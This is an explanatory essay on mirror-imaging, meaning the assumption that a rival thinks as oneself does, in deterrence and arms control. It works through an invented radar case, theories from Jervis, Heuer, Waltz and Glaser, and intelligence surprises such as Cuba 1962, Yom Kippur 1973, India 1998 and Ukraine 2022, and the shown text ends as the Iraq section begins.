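# Mirror-imaging and assumptions about adversary motives in arms control and deterrence

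## What does it mean to assume a rival is like us?

Mirror-imaging is the habit of assuming that a rival has the same motives, priorities, beliefs or way of reasoning as oneself. Writers on intelligence work usually treat it as an error. It matters in deterrence and arms control because governments have to guess what a rival government wants and can rarely find out directly. Psychologists and historians have also described the reverse mistake, in which officials attribute to a rival a malice or strangeness they would never attribute to themselves. Governments have made both mistakes, so advising them that rivals are or are not like themselves is of little use unless the adviser says in what respect.

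### Four assumptions in one answer

An invented case helps separate the ways we might assume a rival is like us. A northern state builds a radar station twenty kilometres from its border with a southern neighbour. The station can spot aircraft coming north, but it can also track southern aircraft as they take off from their bases, which would help anyone planning to destroy them. An official in the southern defence ministry asks why the north built it, and a colleague replies, "For the same reason we would, to get warning of an attack." The colleague is making four assumptions.

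One such assumption concerns motives, meaning what a government ultimately wants, such as safety, status, territory or staying in power. The colleague assumes that because the south wants safety, the north does too. Even if that is right, the two governments may differ in their priorities, their beliefs and how they make decisions. The north may put the return of a lost valley ahead of its safety, believe that southern troops are about to abandon that valley, and decide such matters by an old army rule that no stretch of border goes unwatched.

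Two governments can rank their shared aims in the same order and still not have all the same aims. Both may put safety above trade and trade above prestige, while the northern one also wants a shrine across the border that nobody in the south cares about. The southern ministry then still has no idea what the radar is for. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, thought differences of this kind especially hard to notice. A statesman may know that he faces an opponent but fail to see that the opponent is "playing an entirely different game".

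A government may also wrongly assume that its rival believes the same facts. The south knows that half its aircraft cannot fly because they lack spare parts, while the north counts airframes in satellite pictures and sees a force twice as strong. Jervis argued that two parties who each assume that the other has the same background information will misread each other even when neither intends to deceive. In one of his examples, both parties belonged to the same government. In November 1941 Washington warned General Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. Short took the words to mean sabotage, and Washington wrongly believed that he had received the intercepted Japanese messages that would have told him otherwise. Governments that agree on the facts may still differ in other ways. For example, both may accept the same figures for every aircraft and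 runway, but one may want the radar for an invasion that the other would never contemplate.

The remaining assumption is that the north reasons from its aims and facts to a decision as the south would. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive one another, reviews relevant experiments. In some, researchers described a situation and asked people what would happen next. American participants more often expected the present trend to continue, and Chinese participants more often expected it to change. Two ministries that differed in this way could look at the same ten years of aircraft purchases and prepare for different futures. It is doubtful how far these results can be relied on, since Abbe also cites a comparison of Americans and Chinese on twelve mental tasks that found very few differences, and volunteers in an experiment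 are a poor stand-in for a general staff. Two parties can also reason alike and have nothing else in common, as a burglar and a householder may when they weigh their risks with equal care.

### Motive, intention and capability

Capability is what a government can do, and it is often the easiest thing to observe from outside. For example, the south can estimate the radar's range from the size of its antenna. An intention is what a government plans to do, which depends on its beliefs and opportunities as well as its motives. Jervis defined intention broadly, as how a state feels it will act in a wide range of future contingencies, and added that a government may not know its own intentions in this sense.

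An analyst can correctly identify a rival's motive and still badly misjudge its plans. A northern government that wants only safety may intend to stay on the defensive behind its radar for decades. But if it becomes convinced that the south will attack in the spring, the same wish for safety may lead it to plan a strike for the winter before.

Perspective taking means deliberately imagining a situation as another party sees it, and it does not require approving of that party. Abbe distinguishes it from concern for someone and from sharing that person's feelings, both of which are also called empathy. A southern officer can work out what frightens the northern general staff without wishing it well. Abbe finds mixed results in experiments on whether perspective taking helps between competitors.

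### Two meanings of "mirror image"

The phrase "mirror image" has two meanings in this field, and they lead to almost contrary advice. Intelligence analysts use it to mean projection, or attributing one's own thoughts to someone else. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, defines mirror-imaging as filling gaps in one's own knowledge by assuming that the other side will probably act as the United States would under similar circumstances. An American analyst who begins a sentence with "if I were a Russian intelligence officer" is already mirror-imaging, because the analyst imagines being in the Russian's position but keeps American aims, information and habits of thought. Heuer compares the difficulty to chess, in which players see their own options fairly well but find it much harder to see the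 board as their opponent does.

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes a case from 1977, when American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, tended to dismiss the evidence because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. They relied on their own view of South Africa's interests instead of asking how its government saw them. Heuer warns against mirror-imaging on the grounds that people in other cultures do not think as Americans do, but this case does not require so broad an explanation. South African officials could have wanted safety and reasoned just as Americans did, yet taken a different view of their enemies. Heuer accepts that an analyst with no insight into the other side's thinking may have no alternative to mirror-imaging,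 but says the analyst should never put much confidence in the result.

The social psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner meant something else by the phrase in 1961. He spoke conversational Russian, and after visiting the Soviet Union he reported that the distorted picture of Americans he met there was "curiously similar to our view of them", as Abbe quotes him. Each side saw the other as the aggressor and itself as peaceful, and Bronfenbrenner warned that these beliefs could be self-fulfilling. "Reciprocal hostile images" is a clearer name for what he found. Heuer's analyst overestimates how alike the two sides are, whereas the people Bronfenbrenner described underestimated it. They did not see that the other side feared them and had an equally good opinion of itself.

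A US Army course at Fort Leavenworth used to teach an exercise called the "four ways of seeing", in which students compared how we see ourselves, how we see them, how they see us and how they see themselves. Abbe observes that the two sides often have the same overwhelmingly negative view of each other, and that their views of themselves can be just as alike and blindly positive. In the radar case, each ministry would call its own station a precaution and the neighbour's a preparation for war.

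Writers have mixed the two meanings. Charles Baroch (1982), in *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, a Heritage Foundation report on policy towards the Soviet Union, dismissed the 1960s idea of convergence between the two systems as a myth and the détente of the 1970s as an illusion. By then, Bronfenbrenner's phrase had become a warning to Americans against assuming the Soviets were like them. Abbe's monograph uses both senses. In the opening pages, Abbe takes up Bronfenbrenner's sense and sees mirror imaging again in how Washington and Beijing each describe the other as expansionist. A few pages later, Abbe advises security officials that they must consider differences as well as similarities in how people think to avoid mirror imaging, which is advice against projection.

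An analyst who heeds Heuer's warning may overcorrect and treat the rival as uniquely hostile, or as so alien that ordinary reasons do not apply to it. Some Western officials came close to this in 1983, when they found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders feared a NATO attack. Bronfenbrenner gave an everyday example, which Residua's *Young Trees* (1983) reproduces. An American schoolchild asked him why the Russians had trees along a road. He asked the class the same question, and one pupil suggested that the trees stopped people from seeing what was going on beyond the road, another that planting them made work for prisoners. He then asked why American roads had trees. The children said they were for shade and to keep the dust down.

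That anecdote comes from a single classroom. Jervis made the general claim that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, though he offered it as a hypothesis and gave no count of cases. He also saw that a government might reasonably choose not to correct this bias. Wrongly trusting an enemy may be much less likely than entering a needless arms race, but if it would also do far more harm, a cautious government can prefer to err toward suspicion, even if it is wrong more often.

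### Deterrence, arms control and the security dilemma

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the rival expect to lose more than it would gain. In the simplest version, the north would gain *G* by seizing the disputed valley, would lose *C* if the south carried out a threat to retaliate, and puts the probability of retaliation at *p*. The threat deters if *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. The south can threaten a heavier punishment, which raises *C*, or fortify the valley so that an attack would probably fail, which lowers the gain the north can expect. Whether either works depends on the northern government's own estimates. *G* and *C* depend on what it wants and how it ranks those wants, *p* depends on what it believes, and the comparison assumes that it decides by weighing gains against losses. A southern minister who fills in these values from southern preferences is mirror-imaging,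 and may threaten something the northern leaders would not much mind losing.

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use. The two states might agree to keep radars fifty kilometres back from the border, with or without verification (ways of checking whether a party keeps an agreement). A confidence-building measure is a more modest, voluntary step that reduces surprise without limiting any weapon, such as telling the neighbour in advance when the radar will start work. Enemies can do all of this while still disagreeing about who owns the valley, because both may want a standoff that is cheaper or less likely to lead to accidental war. But the negotiators need to find a shared aim, and a negotiator who guesses at it from his own government's wishes may guess wrong.

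American arguments about Soviet missiles show projection entering both arms control and deterrence. In the 1960s the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, adopted a standard called assured destruction, under which the United States needed only enough weapons to devastate the Soviet Union in retaliation. He settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles when some in the Air Force wanted 10,000. The Soviet Union then built bigger missiles that could carry heavier warheads, or more of them. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Mirror Imaging* describes how American doves assumed that Soviet leaders, as human beings, understood what nuclear war would mean and were practising deterrence as best they could. Hawks such as Paul Nitze, who campaigned against the SALT II treaty of 1979 on long-range nuclear arms, concluded that Moscow meant to fight and win such a war, and they wanted American forces that could do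 the same. The post treats both camps as guilty of mirror-imaging. The label fits the doves easily, but it fits Nitze only if he favoured a war-fighting strategy first and then read it into Soviet behaviour. If he inferred the strategy from the missiles and then copied it, he was imitating a rival rather than mirror-imaging.

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe. Suppose that the north really did build its radar for warning. The south can observe the station's range but not its purpose, so it moves anti-aircraft missiles to the border. Northern officials, who know they meant no harm, conclude that only a state with hostile plans would object to a radar, and they order more aircraft. The historian Herbert Butterfield, whom Jervis quotes, wrote in 1951 that you feel your own fear vividly but "you cannot enter into the other man's counter-fear",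 since you know that you want nothing from him except your safety and forget that he cannot see inside your mind. Each government here has projected its own beliefs onto the other and then drawn a false conclusion about the other's motives. The north assumes the south knows the radar is harmless, so it can explain the missiles only as malice. Mirror-imaging about beliefs can therefore lead each state to see the other's motives as hostile.

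All this supposes that the north is a security seeker, a state that arms because it fears attack and would stop if it felt safe. It may instead be an expansionist state, which wants more than safety and would exploit a rival's restraint. In that case, the southern missiles are a sensible response, and the south could lose its valley by making a conciliatory gesture. Jervis thought a similar disagreement lay behind the American debate of the 1960s between spiral theorists, who saw the Cold War as a spiral of misperception, and those who trusted deterrence. He argued that the two sides were divided by their views of what the Soviet Union wanted, not by their values, methods or general views of international relations. The spiral theorists believed it was a frightened power content with the status quo, but in his view they had offered little or no evidence for this.

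## Which motives can rival governments be expected to share?

The spiral theorists may have had little evidence about Soviet leaders in particular, but they could have argued more generally that Soviet leaders were human beings, and that human beings everywhere want certain things. President John F. Kennedy made this argument on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In *American University Commencement Address*, Kennedy (1963) reminded Americans of what they had in common with the Russians: "We all cherish our children's futures. And we are all mortal."

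### The case from common humanity

Those two sentences prove little alone, since people who knew they were mortal and had children have started many wars. The full argument begins with the premise that people in both countries want to live and want their children to live. The Soviet people had particular reason to fear another war, because the last one had killed at least 20 million of them and devastated a third of their territory. Winning a nuclear war would not protect either side, because the two strongest powers would be the main targets. Kennedy expected that within 24 hours both would lose everything they had built. Each government therefore has its own reason to accept limits that make such a war less likely, and to keep to them afterwards. Kennedy thought that even the most hostile nations would keep treaty obligations that served their own interest, "and only those treaty obligations".

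This argument requires the Soviet government's decision-makers to fear destruction, but it doesn't require anyone to trust or like that government, or to suppose that it values freedom. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave a reason to expect states to want to survive, whoever runs them. As *Reckless States and Realism* (2019) restates his theory, Waltz assumed that states have no authority above them and that their primary motive is to survive. With nobody to call for help, a state that neglects its own defence is likely to lose its independence eventually, much as a firm that ignores its costs is likely to go bankrupt. Most of the states that exist at any time will therefore be ones that took care to protect themselves.

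Competition between states is slow to eliminate those that neglect their survival. A state with an ocean around it or a strong protector can survive careless governments for generations, and a reckless government can ruin its neighbours before anyone removes it. Waltz also assumed for simplicity that states seek to survive, and accepted that they might value other things more. Even if the assumption holds, it does not lead to peace, because Waltz deduced from it that states will try to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals, and two rivals cannot both succeed.

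### Fear, honour and interest

A much older list of common motives comes from a debate at Sparta in 432 BC, when Sparta's allies were urging it to fight Athens. In the account by the Greek historian Thucydides, Athenian envoys replied that fear had first driven Athens to build its empire, and that honour and interest came later. They said it was now unsafe to let the empire go, because any city that left would join Sparta. They argued that Athens had merely yielded to "three of the strongest motives, fear, honour, and interest", and that the Spartans in its place would have made themselves just as hated.

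The three motives may not be Thucydides' own theory of why states act, although later writers often treat them that way. Much of his history consists of paired speeches by people arguing opposite sides, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* points out. The envoys who listed the motives were defending an empire, and "you would have done the same" is a common defence. Their list is still more useful than assuming that survival is the only motive, because it allows for a government that feels quite safe and wants something anyway.

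The Spartan king Archidamus also argued that the two sides were alike. He told the assembly that Spartans learn to think their enemies' schemes resemble their own, and that they should not believe there is "much difference between man and man". He inferred from this that Athens had probably planned well, not that it was peaceful, and that Sparta should spend two or three years finding money and allies before it fought. The assembly voted for war anyway. Thucydides thought it did so mainly because it feared the growth of Athenian power. The Athenians had also put fear first among their own motives. Two governments can have the same motive and fight because of it, as the northern and southern governments might if both wanted the disputed valley.

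Kennedy recognised that honour can motivate rival governments. He warned that nuclear powers must never leave an adversary to choose between a humiliating retreat and a nuclear war, which implies that leaders may not always put survival first. He was less perceptive about fear. When a recent Soviet text on strategy described a real threat of preventive war by the United States, he dismissed this as one of its "wholly baseless and incredible claims" and quoted scripture: "The wicked flee when no man pursueth." He accepted that the Russian people hated war as much as Americans did, but not that their government sincerely feared attack. Like the people Butterfield described, he seems to have assumed that his rivals knew he meant no harm.

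According to American University, the Soviet leader Khrushchev received Kennedy's speech warmly, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months. This is only weak evidence for the argument from common humanity, because Kennedy also used the speech to announce that the three leaders had already agreed to hold talks, and to offer to stop testing in the atmosphere as long as others did.

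### From people to governments

Even if nearly everyone has these motives, governments may not act on them as ordinary people would. Few people reach the top of a government without unusual ambition, and revolutionaries also need an unusual tolerance of danger. Fidel Castro landed in Cuba in 1956 with about eighty men, lost most of them within days, and was running the country a little over two years later. A man with that history may think a risky plan more likely to succeed than most parents would.

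Leaders sometimes see the public as more reckless than themselves, as Khrushchev did during the missile crisis. In *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Castro and Khrushchev, 1962), an exchange of letters from the end of the crisis, Khrushchev responded to reports that some Cubans disliked his decision to withdraw the missiles. He wrote that if the leaders had given in to popular feeling, war would probably have broken out and killed millions, and the survivors would have blamed the leaders for it. He had reason to say this because he was justifying a retreat, but a public can be angrier than its government and know less about the risks.

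A regime's survival can also conflict with its people's. Suppose a mob would hang the northern generals if they gave up the valley. Giving it up might then be the safest course for northerners but fatal for the generals, who have to make the decision. North Korea's government kept one of the world's largest armies through the famine of the 1990s, which killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Rulers like these fully share the motive of survival, but for themselves. Kennedy's argument still applies to them in the case of nuclear war, which would probably kill them too. It is much weaker for a smaller war that they can expect to survive in the capital.

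A government also does not act as one person. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile, without Moscow's approval. Khrushchev reproached Castro for it the next day. Castro defended his own gunners' orders to shoot, but suggested that Khrushchev ask the Soviet command in Cuba what had happened to that plane. Organisations within a government may also have their own interests. An army can want a bigger budget, a favourite weapon or more freedom to act without anyone in it wanting a war. Khrushchev told Castro that "militarists in the Pentagon" were looking for a pretext to wreck the agreement that Kennedy was about to make.

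Ideology can change what a leader counts as a loss, and so which threats will deter him. A leader who cares mainly about a class, a faith or a race may accept deaths for the sake of victory that a leader who cares about each citizen would count as losses. But an ideological leader may still feel ordinary fear. *Perceived Images* (Frei 1986), a survey of Western scholarship on the Soviet Union for the United Nations, discusses ultimate Soviet motives under the heading "ideology and obsession with security".

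### Security seekers and expansionist states

The political scientist Charles Glaser sorts rivals into insecure states, which seek security, and greedy states, which seek to expand. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) sets out the standard advice for dealing with each. A government should deter a greedy state by building up its strength and making its resolve clear, but with an insecure state it has to take the security dilemma into account.

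An expansionist or "greedy" state can weigh its gains and losses as coolly as any other. The aims that Glaser lists for such states include national causes, great-power status, the spread of an ideology and the ambitions of a ruler, all of which are as human as the wish for safety. A president who cherishes his children's future may want to leave them a larger country. A security-seeking state may also attack a neighbour to gain a buffer or remove a threat. A government therefore cannot infer which type it faces from the humanity it shares with its rival, and a single invasion may not settle the matter either.

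Many states may be both insecure and greedy, as Athens was if its envoys told the truth about its motives. In an earlier article, Glaser argued that Jervis's models of spirals and deterrence left out such states. He now thinks Russia may be one, since it believes Ukraine should belong to it and also feels threatened by NATO's expansion. If he is right, Western commentators who blame the war on Russian ambition and those who blame it on Russian fear have each identified a real motive, and are wrong only to deny the other. NATO would also have had no good policy, because restraint might have delayed the invasion without preventing it, and admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure.

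The dispute over Taiwan shows how much these labels depend on one's starting assumptions. Chinese officials consider the island part of their homeland, so they regard taking it by force as a matter of security. The United States takes no official position on Taiwan's final status but opposes using force to decide it. Glaser calls this a dispute over the status quo that a security dilemma makes worse. An American official may correctly assume that Beijing seeks security but misjudge what it wants to protect.

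We cannot tell from Glaser's types how many governments belong to each. In a related criticism, John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago objects that the wider theory behind them is normative and not explanatory, meaning that it sets out how states should choose without explaining what they actually do (Mearsheimer 2019).

### Hitler, Mao and Castro

People who doubt that all leaders have ordinary human motives often cite Hitler, Mao or Castro. A leader who does something appalling may want something that others don't, but he may also give ordinary goals unusual priorities, or hold a belief that makes the act seem sensible to him.

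Like many earlier conquerors, Hitler wanted land, revenge for a lost war and national greatness. He even appealed to the welfare of future Germans, saying they would go hungry without land in the east. His hatred of Jews drew on a false belief that they were conspiring against Germany, and someone who held that belief might well have been afraid. But the belief does not account for everything he did. In the spring and summer of 1944, his government deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary, most of them to their deaths at Auschwitz, while its retreating armies were short of trains and labour. By then he was willing to weaken Germany's military to carry out the killing, and nobody could have predicted that from common motives alone.

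Hitler's priorities were also unusual. In March 1945, with the war lost, he ordered the destruction of Germany's own bridges, factories and supplies. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, later reported him as saying that it was unnecessary to preserve what the German people would need to survive, because they had proved the weaker side. Waltz's filter did remove this regime, but only after twelve years and tens of millions of deaths.

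Mao made his most notorious remarks on 18 November 1957, at a conference of Communist and workers' parties in Moscow. He guessed that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, and thought this estimate was probably too low. He then said that "it would not be that bad even if it were a half" (Mao 1957, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech*). He had told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would grow back within a century.

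In the same speech, Mao also called such a war "very scary" and said his side did not want it, though the imperialists might impose it. A few minutes earlier he had asked for fifteen years of peace, in which China might raise its steel output from about 5 million tons a year to 40 million and overtake England. National strength and safety are ordinary aims. Yet he also put the victory of socialism above the lives of perhaps a billion people, which was easier because he believed that the war would destroy imperialism and socialism would survive.

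Mao may have been bluffing. China had no atomic bomb in 1957 ("we just have grenades", he said), and a weak state gains if its enemies think they cannot frighten it. He was also trying to persuade delegates who were still impressed by American power. Frei cautioned that American and Soviet official statements made the two governments seem less able to co-operate than they were in practice, and Mao's speech may be misleading in the same way. When Chinese guns shelled islands held by the Nationalists in 1958, Mao ordered them not to fire on the American ships escorting supplies there, evidently because he did not want to risk the kind of war he had talked about.

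Castro's letter to Khrushchev is harder to dismiss as rhetoric, because he was privately advising an ally during a crisis. On 26 October 1962, he predicted in *Fidel Castro's Letter* that the Americans would attack within 24 to 72 hours, more likely with an air strike than an invasion. If they invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them launch the first nuclear strike against it, and that would be "the moment to eliminate this danger forever". Khrushchev read this as a proposal to launch a nuclear attack. He replied that it would start a world war in which Cuba would be the first to burn, and that Communists struggled against imperialism "not in order to die" but to win.

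Khrushchev's reply did not address the condition Castro had set. With American troops occupying the island, Castro could have expected to lose his government and quite possibly his life. He also seems to have believed that the Americans might go on to attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. Given those beliefs, he would have had little left to lose from a Soviet strike, and it might have saved his ally. This calculation leaves out the Cuban people, whom he described only as ready to resist heroically. The Cuban writer Regina Coyula focuses on this passage and gives her verdict in her title, *He Failed to Immolate His People to End Yankee Imperialism*. In a 1992 television interview quoted by the socialist newspaper The Militant, Castro said that Cuba had not wanted war but "an honorable solution".

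Castro may have been sincere in the interview, and Coyula may still be right. Castro's conduct on 28 October fits both accounts, since he agreed to hold his gunners' fire while negotiations lasted but refused on principle to allow inspections of Cuban territory. He wanted safety and honour, as the Athenians had, and ranked honour very high once he thought safety was gone. Ideology cannot fully explain this, because Khrushchev was also a Communist and had much the same opinion of American militarists. But Khrushchev had far more left to lose and a settlement within reach.

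### What a government may presume

A government that knows nothing else about a rival may presume that the rival's leaders want to stay alive and in power, fear attack, resent humiliation, and prefer to get what they want with little loss or effort. So it can expect almost any rival to avoid an unprovoked nuclear war, which would endanger the leaders, the regime and the country. This expectation is less reliable when leaders think they are about to lose everything anyway, as Castro did in October 1962 and Hitler did in March 1945. A government that relies on its rival's wish to survive should therefore leave the rival some chance of survival.

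A government has much less reason to assume it knows how a rival ranks its aims. The rival may care more about its cause, its hold on power or a lost province than about the lives of its citizens, and it may want much more than safety. It may also disagree about who is threatening whom, or about which risks are worth running. Khrushchev did not want a nuclear war, but he still sent missiles to Cuba, which American analysts had judged unlikely in September 1962.

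## When did governments go wrong by assuming a rival reasoned as they did?

Investigators later blamed several surprises, including Khrushchev's missiles, on analysts who expected a rival to reason as they did. Egypt surprised Israel in 1973, India surprised the United States with nuclear tests in 1998, and Russia surprised much of Europe by invading Ukraine in 2022. Before the 2003 Iraq war, American analysts made a related mistake by taking Saddam Hussein's evasions as proof that he had forbidden weapons. All five rivals had motives the analysts could have recognised. The mistakes were mostly about what the rivals believed and how they ranked their aims.

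### Missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships were carrying growing quantities of arms to Cuba. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), dated 19 September, concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Castro's government from what it and the Cubans saw as a danger of American attack. The CIA's analysts showed more insight here than Kennedy did the following June, when he dismissed Soviet fears as baseless. They also considered whether Moscow might send medium- and intermediate-range missiles, and accepted that these would give it a considerable military advantage. But they thought Soviet leaders would see that an offensive base might provoke the intervention they were trying to prevent, and that it would mean taking far more risk than they had before. An American U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October.

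Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, ran the CIA office responsible for the estimate. Like many academics of his time, he believed the social sciences had made human behaviour much easier to forecast, as Scoblic (2018) recounts in *Beacon and Warning*. He defended his analysts in a secret article, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent 1964).

Kent's defence began with the lack of direct evidence. Observers in Cuba had supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months to 14 October, and the CIA's inspector general later found only eight that could be connected with the missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made an analyst stop and think, but none had arrived by 19 September. The analysts therefore relied on what they knew of Soviet policy. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed Moscow knew how furious Americans were about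 having a Communist government in Cuba. They could not see why Moscow would take such a great risk there.

Kent thought the analysts had judged the risk correctly and Khrushchev had misjudged it. They had missed his decision to deploy the missiles, Kent wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Moscow might have taken Washington's acceptance of setbacks at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos as a loss of nerve. It might also have been swayed by the hope of a large military gain and failed to consider what would happen if it had to back down. Kent wrote that the analysts realised on 15 October that they had been wrong about how well the Soviets understood the American mood, and on 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, that he now knew he had misread it. The days in between had confirmed the analysts' own reading of that mood, and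 Kent claimed that this validated their estimate "in a way".

Some critics had told Kent that his staff should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes. He replied that this was like telling pastry cooks about flour, because his Soviet experts always tried to reason like the Soviet leadership, but they could not have foreseen that an aberrant faction would briefly get its way. He also rejected the safer course of predicting the worst that Moscow could do, since policymakers would either stop listening or be frightened into doing something drastic. He argued that anyone forecasting a foreign statesman's behaviour has to assume that he is sane, consults advisers, knows his country's interests and is well informed. If such a man does something that looks suicidal, and no hard evidence has revealed his plans, Kent thought analysts would probably get him wrong every time.

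The weakest part of this defence is the assumption that Khrushchev was well informed, and Kent partly conceded this. He suspected that Moscow trusted stolen documents more than reports from its own ambassador in Washington, who must have sensed how Americans felt about Cuba. Khrushchev's decision depended on what he thought the Americans would do. The analysts understood American opinion better than he did, but this didn't help them predict his decision and may have hurt, because they assumed he had the same knowledge.

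Smith (2007) made a similar criticism in *The Perils of Analysis*, published in the CIA's own journal. He wrote that the analysts imagined a decision-maker who was essentially a "Russian-speaking Western rational actor" and understood American public opinion. Nobody seems to have checked whether Khrushchev understood it. Smith also disagreed with Kent about what the mistake had been. Citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, he argued that Khrushchev thought the United States aggressive, not weak, and was very worried about losing Cuba to an invasion. Khrushchev expected the missiles, once operational, to stop the Americans from acting. The analysts had noticed the same fear but assumed it would make him careful.

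Khrushchev's decision may not have been quite the mistake Kent took it for. He had hoped to prevent an invasion of Cuba and very nearly provoked one, according to an American Scholar review of Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis. But Kennedy ended the crisis by promising not to invade and secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Castro stayed in power for more than forty years. Khrushchev took an enormous risk and was lucky, but he got what the analysts had said he mainly wanted.

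### Ukraine in 2022

Some European officials could have defended themselves as Kent did after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The CIA and Britain's MI6 had sent Kyiv memos about the threat at the end of October 2021, according to NDTV's *Invasion They Saw Coming*. The Guardian later interviewed more than 100 insiders to investigate how the two agencies learned of the plan and why other countries' services did not believe them (reprinted in the Taipei Times, 2026).

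European intelligence services doubted that Putin would attack because the force on the border was clearly too small to hold down the Ukrainians who might resist it. Even on Moscow's own estimates, they reckoned, about 4 million people might oppose an occupying army, according to a summary of the investigation by the Latvian news site bb.lv (2026). German intelligence accepted that Russia might take some military action but ruled out a full-scale invasion aimed at Kyiv, as Hvylya relates in *Eight hours before the invasion, Germany's spy chief flew into Kyiv*. Bruno Kahl, head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had flown in for meetings planned for the next day, and Polish intelligence had to help get him out.

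The Europeans were right that the force was too small. The Russian army failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the area within about six weeks. But Putin apparently expected to install a compliant government quickly, and a country that gave up in days would not need a large army to hold it. If Moscow did foresee 4 million opponents, it presumably thought they would do little once their government was gone.

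The British and Americans did better largely because they had detailed information about the Kremlin's war plans, and so had less need to ask what a sensible leader would do. Even they were slow to conclude that Putin had decided to invade. The Intercept (2022) quoted a senior American official as saying that the CIA reported through January that he had not. The services that foresaw the invasion also expected a swift Russian victory, as Silicon Curtain notes in *A War Foretold*, and Putin made the same mistake.

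Some Europeans may have misread Putin's motives as well as his beliefs. After six hours of talks in the Kremlin that February, French President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had "secured an assurance" that Russia would not escalate. President Biden spoke to Putin by telephone on 12 February and found him uninterested in negotiating, according to Hvylya's *Don't listen, it's nonsense*. If Macron thought the troops on the border were a bargaining tool, he underestimated how much Putin wanted control of Ukraine itself. How badly German intelligence failed is also disputed. Michaels records in *Caught off guard* that BND officials have argued they gave warnings that nobody heeded.

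### Egypt in 1973 and India in 1998

In 1973, Israel misjudged what its enemies would count as success. The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the surprise attack, blamed military intelligence for clinging to "the conception". This was the assumption that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Egypt did not yet have that air power, so Israeli intelligence saw no threat of imminent war. On 1 and 3 October, a lieutenant in the Southern Command gave his superior papers on Egyptian war preparations. His superiors ignored them, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

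The rule rested on the idea that Arab governments would not start a war they could not win. As Brookings' *The fog of certainty* explains, Israelis thought of winning in purely military terms and supposed that Egypt would have to retake by force the land it had lost in 1967. President Anwar Sadat did not want to fight for nothing either, but he thought a symbolic victory would be enough. If his army could cross the Suez Canal and hold some ground on the far side, he could break the diplomatic deadlock. He did not need to destroy Israel's airfields to do that, because anti-aircraft missiles could keep Israeli aircraft away from the canal while infantry with anti-tank missiles stopped Israeli tanks. Both defences worked for several days, as The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) describes. Israel recovered and crossed the canal itself, but Egypt got Sinai back under the 1979 peace treaty.

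Much of the Israeli conception, however, came from Egyptian secrets that Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor, had passed to Israel, rather than from assuming that Egypt reasoned as Israel did. Sadat changed his plans in late 1972, and the commission wrote that the conception had "become obsolete", which implies that it was once sound. Some writers also doubt that the conception mattered so much. Golda Meir's government set up the commission, and *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (Oren, 2022) describes a continuing dispute over whether intelligence officers or politicians were to blame. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune) argues that documents from the period refute the commission's explanation of the initial failure.

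India's Hindu nationalist BJP promised in its 1998 election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", formed a government in March and began nuclear testing on 11 May. American intelligence failed to predict the tests. The CIA's director asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out why, and the CIA (1998) published a transcript of his news conference. Jeremiah said that officials in both intelligence and policy had an "everybody thinks like us" mindset and had assumed that the BJP "would behave as we behave". They expected politicians to drop a campaign promise once they saw how hard governing was, and could not see why India would give up the economic benefits it would lose by testing.

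American analysts had misread India's priorities. India's ambassador in Washington, Naresh Chandra, told PBS after the first tests that if things had gone on as before, the neighbours might have thought India "of no military consequence at all". The analysts had also overlooked the government's circumstances, assuming that an Indian leader was as secure in office as an American president. The BJP's previous spell in office had lasted 13 days, and its new coalition had 14 parties, so Jeremiah thought its leaders had been determined to move as fast as they could. An American president who might lose office within a fortnight could well have hurried too.

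The Indians also hid the preparations well. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for the US Congress, writes that Indian leaders told American officials that a full policy review was under way and that they were unlikely to do anything sudden. They kept the plan to a small circle and avoided work that satellites would easily detect. They may have learned what to avoid in 1995, when American agencies spotted preparations for a test and diplomats apparently persuaded India to call it off. By Jeremiah's account, only one analyst was regularly working on the problem. When a reporter asked him how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much an Indian success, he said it was "about equal."

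### Iraq and the inspectors

In October 2002, the CIA published *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, which stated that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons and was hiding large parts of its programmes. Investigators found no stockpiles of these weapons after the invasion. In January 2006, the agency completed an internal review called *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive (2012) later obtained.

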